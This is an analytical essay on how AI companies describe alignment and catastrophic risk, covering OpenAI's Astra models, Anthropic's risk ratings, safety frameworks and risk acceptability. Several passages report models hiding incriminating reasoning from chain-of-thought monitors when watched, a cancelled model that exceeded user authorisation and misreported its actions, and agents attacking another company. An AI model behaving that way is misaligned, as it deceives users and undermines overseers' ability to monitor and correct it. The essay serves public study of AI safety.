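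The newsletter Transformer reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra could solve maths problems without writing out any reasoning, including some that would take a human expert about half an hour. It did this about ten times better than Sol. Transformer also reports that Astra can deliberately hide incriminating information in its chain of thought, and seems more likely to do so when it suspects someone is watching. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the downward trend in monitorability.

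Some readers thought OpenAI had still claimed too much. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the reported loss of monitorability but objects to other claims in the system card, the longer technical report. It disputes OpenAI's confidence that Astra cannot hide messages inside ordinary-looking text, and argues that OpenAI treated some improvements in Astra's behaviour as good news when they might be warning signs. The second objection is reasonable, because a model that had learned to look good in tests would also show improved behaviour, but it does not show that Astra had learned this.

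РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* describes an article in which OpenAI likewise warns that passing its safety tests does not guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Fixed tests cover only known problems. Auditing agents, AI systems that hunt for a model's failures, can find new problems but cannot show how often they occur in real use. OpenAI therefore combines both with observation of real use. In one of its studies, models that reasoned more about being tested heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases, which fits Li and colleagues' point that awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse.

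### Statements tied to a decision

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), OpenAI reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during an internal trial in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before letting some staff use it again.

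In August OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security. The delay came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and early signs suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI reported that tighter security caused significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

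The clearest case came a month later, on 28 September, when OpenAI announced that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on two points. It sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and it did not always tell them accurately what it had done. Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, adds from the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Jain that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both points and would sometimes turn to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further training.

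GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month when OpenAI cancelled its next version. If OpenAI had a reliable alignment method, the new version should not have been more deceptive than the last one. The cancellation is stronger evidence that OpenAI lacks such a method than any general statement about its alignment research. It also shows that OpenAI's tests can detect some regressions before release.

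On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubted they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody designed.

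卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under the proposed rules, someone outside the training team would write a dissent challenging the argument, and the team would have to answer it. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody answered an urgent safety alert in time, and the company would publish the results of investigations into serious misalignment. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) says the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not govern a release decision like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra. Thezvi would like the company to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He doubts the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but thinks it would be a large improvement.

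OpenAI made its plainest statement on 18 November, when it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The context narrows this a little, because OpenAI was explaining why it keeps models in isolated environments without live internet access during research. It added that alignment becomes increasingly important as models gain broader access, and in its overview of Astra it had called alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour. The company therefore leans more on alignment after release, when it has less control over what a model can reach.

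### The nearest things to a solution claim

In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI launched Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The more natural reading is that Astra is more aligned than any other model, which fits the rest of the company's publications. If "most" applies only to "intelligent", however, OpenAI is claiming that Astra is aligned, which would be a claim to have solved alignment.

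Even on that reading, the slogan goes further than the safety overview. The overview compares Astra with Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and a comparison with one predecessor cannot show that Astra is better aligned than everything Anthropic and Google have released. The overview also includes the loss of monitorability, which the slogan leaves out. A customer who read only the launch post would get a rosier impression than OpenAI's safety staff gave the same day, so the slogan does badly on the test of the whole picture.

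Anthropic has made a similar claim with more hedging. In November 2025 it called Claude Opus 4.5 the most robustly aligned model it had released, and said it suspected the model was the best-aligned from any developer. Such claims rank models but don't show how well aligned any of them is. The best-aligned of five models may still occasionally sabotage its user's work. A model can also rank above its predecessor and pose more risk. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does three times as much harm each time, the expected harm is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times as high.

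Some researchers are optimistic that alignment can be solved. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team before moving to Anthropic, argued in a January 2026 essay that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable.

None of these companies or researchers has stated without qualification that a current model is aligned, or that a method reliably aligns models. The argument for risk claims therefore opposes a position that the leading developers do not openly hold. It still has some use as a warning about what might happen if a regulator or customer insisted on a declaration of alignment. For now, though, developers are more likely to overclaim alignment with a superlative in a launch post.

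### How much each admission is worth

A company's admission that it lacks reliable alignment methods is more informative if it is specific enough to be wrong, if making it disadvantaged the company, if the company also changed a decision, and if outsiders can check it. A company that cares little about alignment can easily say that the problem is hard, so such a statement is weak evidence that the company takes it seriously.

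A company's general admission that it lacks reliable alignment methods can be weaker evidence that it takes alignment seriously than its decision to cancel a flawed product. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with a 50% estimate that a company takes alignment seriously. If a serious company would publish such an admission 90% of the time and an unserious one 80% of the time, perhaps because admissions are fashionable, reading one should raise the estimate only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If a serious company would cancel a flawed product 60% of the time and an unserious one 20% of the time, a cancellation should raise the estimate from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

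The table applies the four questions to the main admissions, including one by Anthropic about Claude Mythos 5.1. The answers are judgements, and "partly" covers a wide range.

| Kind | Who and when | What the company admitted | Specific? | Costly? | Decision changed? | Outsiders can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Anthropic, March 2023 | Nobody knows how to train very powerful AI to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless | No | No | No | No |
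| Field | OpenAI, July 2023 | It has no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI | No | Partly | Yes, a new research team | No |
| Field | Google DeepMind, April 2025 | Safeguards have to work even if the model is misaligned | No | No | No | No |
| Field | OpenAI, 2025 | "We don't know all the answers" | No | No | No | No |
| Field | Altman, November 2026 | Monitorability and alignment will limit progress in the near term | Partly | No | No | No |
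| Model | OpenAI, 3 September 2026 | Models like Astra "could evade our CoT monitors under adversarial conditions" | Yes | Partly | Partly, more monitoring | Partly |
| Model | Anthropic, September 2026 | Its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 was weaker evidence than the one for Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Decision | OpenAI, 20 July 2026 | It saw "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations" | Partly | Partly | Yes, access suspended | No |
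| Decision | OpenAI, August 2026 | It needed "more evidence of alignment" before its largest training run | Partly | Yes | Yes, run delayed | No |
| Decision | OpenAI, 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" | Yes | Yes | Yes, release cancelled | No |
| Decision | OpenAI, 28 September 2026 | Safety cases are still "an aspirational north star" | Partly | Partly | Partly, guidelines coming into use | Not yet |
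| Decision | OpenAI, 18 November 2026 | "We cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" | Partly | Partly | Yes, training without live internet | Not yet |

The admissions that could hurt the company making them are recent, and most are OpenAI's. This doesn't show that OpenAI is more candid than its rivals, because it had more to explain that summer, and Anthropic made its own admissions through its risk ratings. An early general statement can also be more useful than its row in the table suggests. In 2023 few people outside the field knew that nobody had a reliable alignment method, and Anthropic and OpenAI helped make this common knowledge.

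Outsiders cannot test GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI never released it, so they have to take the company's word that the model was deceptive and that its other models are better. OpenAI recently published a record of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for shared capability limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that third parties cannot verify the figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories.

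This may improve. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will put a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- strong tests do not bring out subversion
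- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Thezvi approves of the assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Even so, the third claim is about what has already happened inside OpenAI, and until now the company has been almost the only source of information about that.

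### Why companies might be candid

Admissions can be true whatever the motive behind them. The motive matters for predicting what a company will do when candour no longer pays.

Companies may sometimes warn about their models to advertise how capable they are, but this is a poor explanation for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Investors may take a warning that a model is too dangerous to release freely as a sign that it is very capable. That could explain some statements about cyberattacks, and perhaps even the news that Astra can fool its monitors. But few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work, and Altman did not present the cancellation as a sign of power. Thezvi reports that he described it as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

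Altman's description suggests a more ordinary explanation, quality control. A coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misstates what it did is a bad product, so OpenAI might have cancelled it without any concern for catastrophe. Commercial interest and safety both favored cancelling it, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that behaves well for customers but might be dangerous in ways they never see. The August delay is better evidence, because the run was for future models and no customer would have noticed a flaw in its safeguards for some time.

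Companies might also be admitting dangers because they want regulation. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the US Congress for mandatory national safety requirements on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Critics suspect large companies of wanting rules that would slow their rivals, and a headline linked in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reads "AI safety or market control?" Lehane's proposal would apply only to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier and would exempt start-ups, so it would not obviously protect OpenAI from small competitors. It could still hurt a rival that had spent less on safety. A company seeking regulation has a reason to stress dangers that the whole industry shares. That motive fits the statements about superintelligence better than it fits companies' detailed admissions about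 their own models. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls AI companies "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them.

Legal caution is the remaining explanation, and California's Senate Bill 53 gives companies a specific reason for it. Since January 2026, the law has forbidden developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

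For the law's purposes, a catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model's help in making weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack that it carries out without meaningful human oversight, and its escape from the control of its developer or user. The law therefore treats the main claims in this debate differently:

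- "Our model is aligned, so it cannot escape our control" is a statement about catastrophic risk. A company would struggle to defend it as reasonable after writing that it cannot fully rely on alignment.
- "The risk of our model escaping our control is low" is also covered, but the company is safe if it has reasonable grounds and believes what it says.
- "The world's most aligned model" may not be covered at all, because a ranking of models need not say anything about catastrophe.

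The law thus gives companies a reason to make risk claims rather than solution claims, and leaves room for superlatives. The admissions of 2023 and 2025 came before the law took effect, so it cannot explain them. It also does not require a company to say that it lacks a reliable method. A cautious company could comply with the ban on misleading statements by saying little beyond what the law separately requires it to publish. OpenAI wrote its May 2026 governance framework to meet those publication duties and the European Union's, and the framework covers some risks from models used only inside the company.

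Lawyers also have a reason to discourage admissions. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had safeguards approved by third parties. In his motion, which thezvi quotes, he argued that the defendants "admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works" and concede that the service threatens humanity's survival. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry. If courts treat such admissions as evidence of wrongdoing, companies will have a strong incentive to make fewer of them, and a law against misleading statements would do little to stop them from staying quiet.

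## Whether "low risk" without a number is an honest statement

When an AI company does publish a claim about risk, it usually gives the level in a word or two. Anthropic rated the danger from misaligned models at least five times in a year:

| Date | Models | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" | Bowman and colleagues |
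| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | "very low", after a correction | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "low" | Axios |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 | "low rather than very low" | Anthropic |

The ratings show that the risk rose with Mythos Preview and again after the summer's incidents, but they don't show by how much. The April increase stayed within "very low", so the risk might have gone up by a tenth or become ten times as high.

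The June correction shows how imprecise "low" and "very low" are without numbers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A copy with a changelog that ends on 11 June still has the original summary, in which Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment "remains that risk is low". On 25 June Anthropic changed "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section on alignment risk, and recorded the change. The mistake was an understandable one in a document of more than 300 pages, and it had overstated the danger. But for sixteen days the document contained two different ratings, and a reader who noticed could not have worked out whether they differed by a little or by a factor of a hundred. In August Anthropic deliberately adopted "low", the word it had corrected in June.

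### What a bare label hides

Many people would call both a 1 in 10,000 chance and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe "very low", but the difference matters because the harm is so large. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the first chance amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to 10,000.

A label also mixes the developer's best guess with its doubts about that guess. Anthropic explained its September rating by "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. That is a legitimate reason to report a higher risk, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a developer was 90% sure that the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, but allowed a 10% possibility that it was really 1 in 100. The expected risk was

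0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900

If bad news raises the second possibility to 30%, the expected risk becomes

0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00307, or about 1 in 330

The developer still thinks 1 in 10,000 is the most likely figure, yet the risk it should report has nearly tripled. Anthropic deserves credit for explaining that uncertainty drove the change, but its readers still can't tell how much doubt it had before or has now.

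Doubt can also grow while the label stays the same, so someone who compares only the labels would miss the change. In the August report, Anthropic kept its rating for automated AI research at "low", but with "noticeably less conviction", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report for security specialists. One reason was that Anthropic's models scored too close to the top of its best tests of research tasks to tell them apart.

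Calibration is hard to check when the forecast is a word. Catastrophes are too rare to provide a record, but a company could forecast smaller events, such as whether outside testers will break a particular classifier within three months. Suppose it calls the risk "low" for 20 independent events, and five of them happen. If "low" meant at most 5%, five or more would happen only about once in 400 tries, so the company was badly overconfident. If "low" meant anything below one in three, the company did well. We can't tell which is true unless the company defined "low" beforehand.

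### How people read the words

Climate scientists have tried to give such phrases fixed meanings. In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%, "unlikely" for below 33%, "likely" for above 66% and "very likely" for above 90%.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understood the words as the panel meant them. In a 2009 experiment, 223 volunteers read sentences from the report and wrote down the probability they thought each one conveyed. In most cases their answers differed significantly from the panel's definitions, even when they had the definitions in front of them. Their answers also depended on what they already believed about climate change. In 2014 the team published a larger study, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries,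 and found that readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers understood the terms more as the panel intended when the researchers printed the range beside the word, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

These experiments were about climate forecasts and words like "unlikely", so they are indirect evidence about "low risk" in a report on an AI model. They suggest that readers would misjudge the phrase, though not necessarily in the company's favour. People who interpret every term as closer to 50% would think "very low" meant a greater danger than the company intended. The influence of prior beliefs is the bigger problem for honesty. An investor and a worried campaigner can read the same sentence, assign it very different probabilities, and both conclude that the company agrees with them.

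Readers misunderstood the climate panel's terms even though the panel defined them, so an AI company that says "low risk" without a definition is in a worse position. A statement that gives different readers incompatible impressions fails the test of the whole picture.

### What the frameworks left out

In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer made a broader complaint in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, published the paper in a series but does not endorse every view in that series. The paper examines the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI (the December 2023 version), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and concentrates on Anthropic's and DeepMind's as the stronger ones.

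None of the five companies gave a number for the residual risk it would accept, and none described a process for estimating probabilities. Collman and colleagues wanted each company to commit to estimating the risk from known and unknown dangers, before and after safeguards. They did not insist that the framework include the numbers, because these would need constant updating. OpenAI came closest to naming an acceptable level, because it allowed itself to keep developing models that it rated a "high" risk after safeguards. The critics thought that level far too high.

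They also showed how companies stated their own assessments as facts. They reprinted sentences from the frameworks and added, in curly brackets, the words they thought an accurate writer would have included. Where DeepMind promised safeguards for models "reaching" a dangerous level of ability, they inserted "{assessed as}" before "reaching". Where Anthropic wrote that a standard "is appropriate" for its current models, they inserted "{we believe}". The missing words matter whenever a test misses something. Tests show only the minimum a model can do, and somebody may later get more out of it with better prompts or further training. A promise about models that a company has assessed as dangerous doesn't cover a dangerous model that passed the assessment.

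Collman and colleagues' most serious complaint is about how the companies treat unknown hazards. OpenAI planned to test against the "worst known case", and DeepMind built its thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to harm. Anthropic went further and promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat with substantial risk. In the same document, it said that it did not understand highly persuasive AI models well enough to include them in its commitments. Collman and colleagues called persuasion an obvious counter-example to the promise. Poor understanding of a risk is a reason to assign it a wide range, but Anthropic used it as a reason to leave the risk out.

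They also noticed that Anthropic's promise applied to each threat separately. Even if it were true of each one, the total might still be large. Suppose that a company leaves out 50 independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 0.1% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

No single omission on that list looks substantial, and together they come to about one in twenty.

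Their demand is compatible with the argument for risk claims. They asked for estimates of the total risk and of how reliable the safeguards are, the error rates of the tests, the residual risk the company would accept, and an explanation of each figure. They would have accepted a guess, and gave the example of a 5% chance of catastrophe through routes nobody has anticipated. A developer could supply all of this while admitting that it cannot prove any model aligned. These critics therefore object to how companies carry out the second premise, and do not require alignment to be solved before they will believe a safety claim.

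They think that this research is very likely to cause an extinction-level disaster, and that a fair estimate would expose continued development as reckless, putting off investors and alarming governments. They therefore suspect that the companies avoid numbers on purpose, although they admit that they can only guess at the mix of honest mistakes, habit and motivated reasoning. The incentive they describe is real and resembles the one Karnofsky felt under Anthropic's old policy. But their evidence does not fully support their article's title, because a company that gives no probability for unknown dangers may be assuming that these are negligible, or may simply not know what to write.

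### Scoring twelve frameworks

A more systematic study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), supports much of the complaint. It scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework.

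Each framework received a score on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. Discretionary phrases such as "we may consider" lowered the score. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

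Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the scores are low partly because companies haven't adopted what their rivals already do.

The scores for setting a risk tolerance, the researchers' term for the maximum risk a company will accept, were especially poor. Meta did best with 22%, ahead of OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and nearly all the others scored below 10%. Companies were better at describing the harm than at saying how likely a harm they would tolerate:

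- OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability that it would accept.
- xAI set a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, and no tolerance for losing control of a model.
- Google DeepMind wrote that its thresholds for misalignment were exploratory, and so did not attach "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to them.

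None of the twelve companies expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as keeping the success rate of jailbreaks (tricks for getting past the safeguards) below 1%. Nine of them scored zero on having a process for discovering unknown kinds of risk.

None of the twelve appears to have defined "low" or "very low" as a range of probabilities for a catastrophe. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of various harms from "low" to "very high". NVIDIA's formula multiplied scores for likelihood, severity and observability, but Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that the company had connected it to any particular scenario. Such a score can rank risks by priority, but it doesn't give their probabilities.

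The study measured what companies had written down. A company could score well with a precise but reckless limit, or badly despite careful work that it kept private. The study also left out system cards and risk reports, and it scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not its February 2026 replacement. The results are therefore strong evidence that the frameworks lacked numbers, but weaker evidence about what companies have told the public since.

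### What companies have changed since

Anthropic has answered part of the criticism. It now publishes an overall rating of the risk from its models, which its framework did not contain in 2025. Its August report also allowed for routes to harm that nobody had listed. Its wording has improved too. When Anthropic called the risk low in the September system card, it used the words "we now assess the risk," the kind of phrase that Collman and colleagues had inserted in brackets.

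xAI moved the other way during 2025. Its February draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, xAI had replaced that commitment with a statement that it "may" give vetted outsiders and government agencies fuller versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues add that the draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities and that the final version did not. Grok 4, the model xAI had released in July, scored above the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. If xAI had kept its numbers, anyone could have pointed out that the model exceeded them.

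Readers can see when a company has crossed or moved a numerical limit, but they can't be sure when it has stretched the meaning of a word like "low". That may help explain why companies avoid figures, and it is also an argument for publishing them. Anthropic still rates misalignment risk in words, without stating what range each word covers or giving a limit to compare it with.

### The charge of false precision

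The companies' best reply is that a number would be less honest than a word. Tests cannot confirm very small risks, so any figure for catastrophic risk would rest mostly on judgement. A published estimate of "1 in 5,000" would look like a measurement. Newspapers would repeat it without the caveats, and the company's own managers might start to rely on it. Stelling and colleagues give this reply some support. The best existing practice would have scored 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing risk, and they suggest that the methods for analysing risk may not exist yet.

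However, a word has much the same problem. If "very low" excludes a 10% chance of catastrophe, the company has already claimed to know that the risk is below 10%, and it could print that figure without claiming anything more. If "very low" does not exclude 10%, the company has reassured its readers without telling them anything. The company could also give a range, such as "somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50", which would show readers how uncertain it is, whereas "very low" leaves them to guess.

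Collman and colleagues point to NASA, which publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the limits at which it would halt. For the spacecraft that carry its astronauts to the space station, NASA required the chance of losing a crew to be no worse than 1 in 270, and it estimated 1 in 276 for SpaceX's Crew Dragon. That estimate could not have come from counting failures, because Crew Dragon had hardly flown.

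NASA's history also offers a strong example against using numbers. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, and two were lost, or about 1 in 68. The managers' number was far too low, and it had the false precision that the reply warns against. But because they had given a number, Feynman could show that it was wrong. If both groups had written "very low", the disagreement might have stayed hidden.

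A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three years later a review committee found that the study had greatly understated its margin of error, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. A reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down that March. The critics were right about the overconfidence, but regulators later came to rely on the study's method, with more attention to its uncertainties.

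These comparisons make the case for numbers look somewhat stronger than it is. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor or a rocket by combining failure records for valves, pumps and engines, but nobody has such records for hidden goals in neural networks. An estimate of misalignment risk would be more like an intelligence assessment, in which analysts judge from incomplete evidence whether a rival government is about to act.

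American intelligence agencies and the UN climate panel both define their probability terms with numbers, but the numbers differ. "Very unlikely" means a 5% to 20% chance to the agencies and anything below 10% to the panel, so readers need to know whose scale applies. AI companies could not borrow either scale. The lowest band on the agencies' scale runs from 1% to 5%, and for a catastrophe that could kill millions, the important differences lie far below that. A company would have to write its own scale, perhaps with "low" covering 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and "very low" covering anything smaller.

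Companies may also worry that the public would trust them less if they admitted how wide the range is. Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 participants, published in 2020, one of which ran on the BBC News website. People who saw a statement of uncertainty beside a fact, on topics such as immigration and global warming, noticed that the fact was less certain. Their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of figures. Because those were ordinary facts, often from official sources, a company that admits to a possible 1 in 50 chance of contributing to a catastrophe would presumably lose more trust than a statistics office that reports a margin of error, and some of that loss would be deserved.

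Publishing a range would therefore have drawbacks, but a company could do it without pretending to know more than it does. Whoever sets the limit on acceptable risk could also compare the range with that limit. If a company publishes only the word "low", whether that is honest depends on what the company knows. If it has a private estimate, it is withholding what readers most need, and the statement fails the test of the whole picture even if the estimate is sound. If it has no estimate, it should say so, for instance by writing that it thinks the risk is low but could not tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. Outsiders who see only the label cannot tell whether the company has an estimate.

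## Whether an honest statement of risk makes the risk acceptable

Suppose a company published a correct estimate that its model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe. Nobody would yet know whether the company should run the model. Evidence can show how large the risk is, but whether it is acceptable depends on what people value, what they would get in return and who has the right to choose for them.

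### Measuring a risk and accepting it

Lowrance (1976), in *Of acceptable risk*, treated measuring the risk of hazards such as dangerous products as scientific work, and judging their safety as a personal or political decision. He considered a thing safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. A toxicologist can estimate how many people in a million will develop cancer from a given amount of arsenic in their drinking water. But toxicology can't settle whether a town should accept that risk or pay for a better filter, and the toxicologist has no more say in that decision than anyone else who drinks the water.

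Estimating a risk and deciding whether to take it aren't perfectly separate, because estimates contain choices too. Anthropic, for example, chose to count only catastrophic harm in its formula for expected harm from misalignment. A reader who disagrees with that choice can redo the estimate with a different one, but no estimate alone determines whether to take the risk.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its scaling policy make the final decision on whether a model's benefits justify its risks. They probably know more than anyone else about what the models can do, so they are good people to ask how large the risk is, but that knowledge doesn't give them the authority to accept it for everybody. Most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe do not work for Anthropic, own its shares or use its products, and nobody asked them whether they accept the risk.

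A defender of the company could answer that firms accept risks on other people's behalf every day. A carmaker sells cars knowing that some of them will kill pedestrians. But it must meet safety standards that governments wrote, and courts can make it pay for injuries its defects cause. Few such standards exist for advanced AI, and no company could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed a million people. The defence is stronger where governments could have set limits and did not. Somebody then has to decide in the meantime, and a company that publishes its reasons is preferable to one that doesn't. But a company doesn't gain the authority to decide just because nobody else has decided. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, comes close to conceding this when he writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

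### Absolute and marginal risk

Judging whether a risk is acceptable gets harder when several companies create the same danger. For example, an industry might have five companies with equally capable models and two ways for a catastrophe to happen.

In one, criminals use an AI model to cause it, with a 2% chance each year. They pick one of the five models at random, and if it is unavailable they manage with another three times in four. In the other, a company loses control of its own model. Each company has a 1% chance of this each year, independent of the rest, so the chance that it happens somewhere is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. Company A is wondering whether to shut its model down:

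| Danger | Absolute risk from A's model | Risk from all five | Risk from all if A stops | A's marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model | 0.4% | 2% | 1.9% | 0.1 points |
| A company loses control | 1% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 1 point |

Each of the five companies can truthfully say that it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the danger from criminals. These marginal risks add up to 0.5 points, but the total danger is 2%, and no company reports the remaining 1.5 points. If all five stopped, the whole 2% would disappear.

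Loss of control is different because an accident at a rival does not replace one at A. A's marginal risk is therefore nearly as large as its absolute risk, and the risk from competitors excuses almost none of it. Arguments from marginal risk are much stronger for help with weapons than for misalignment, unless A's departure would change how its rivals behave.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" implies that what rivals do is fixed. That assumption is fair for a company with no influence over its rivals, but less fair for one that leads the industry.

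The policy restricts the use of this argument. It applies special rules if Anthropic determines that the absolute risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and if it justifies going ahead partly by comparison with others. It must then publish four things:

- what it knows about its competitors' abilities and safeguards
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits, if any, of carrying on
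- what it did to warn the public and press for regulation

If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. These requirements constrain the company, and an outsider could check most of the required disclosures. But Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high and how large a role the comparison played.

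Competitors' conduct can also raise Anthropic's standards. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay.

The August 2026 Risk Report covers both kinds of risk, and thezvi welcomes this. Anthropic rated the dangers from misalignment and from automated research as "low", so it has little need to excuse them by comparison with rivals. The comparison would matter more for chemical and biological weapons, because a criminal can switch models. But *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic formalised only the misalignment part of its analysis. Outsiders will therefore find it hardest to see how much the comparison contributes to the analysis of these weapons, where it is most likely to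 contribute.

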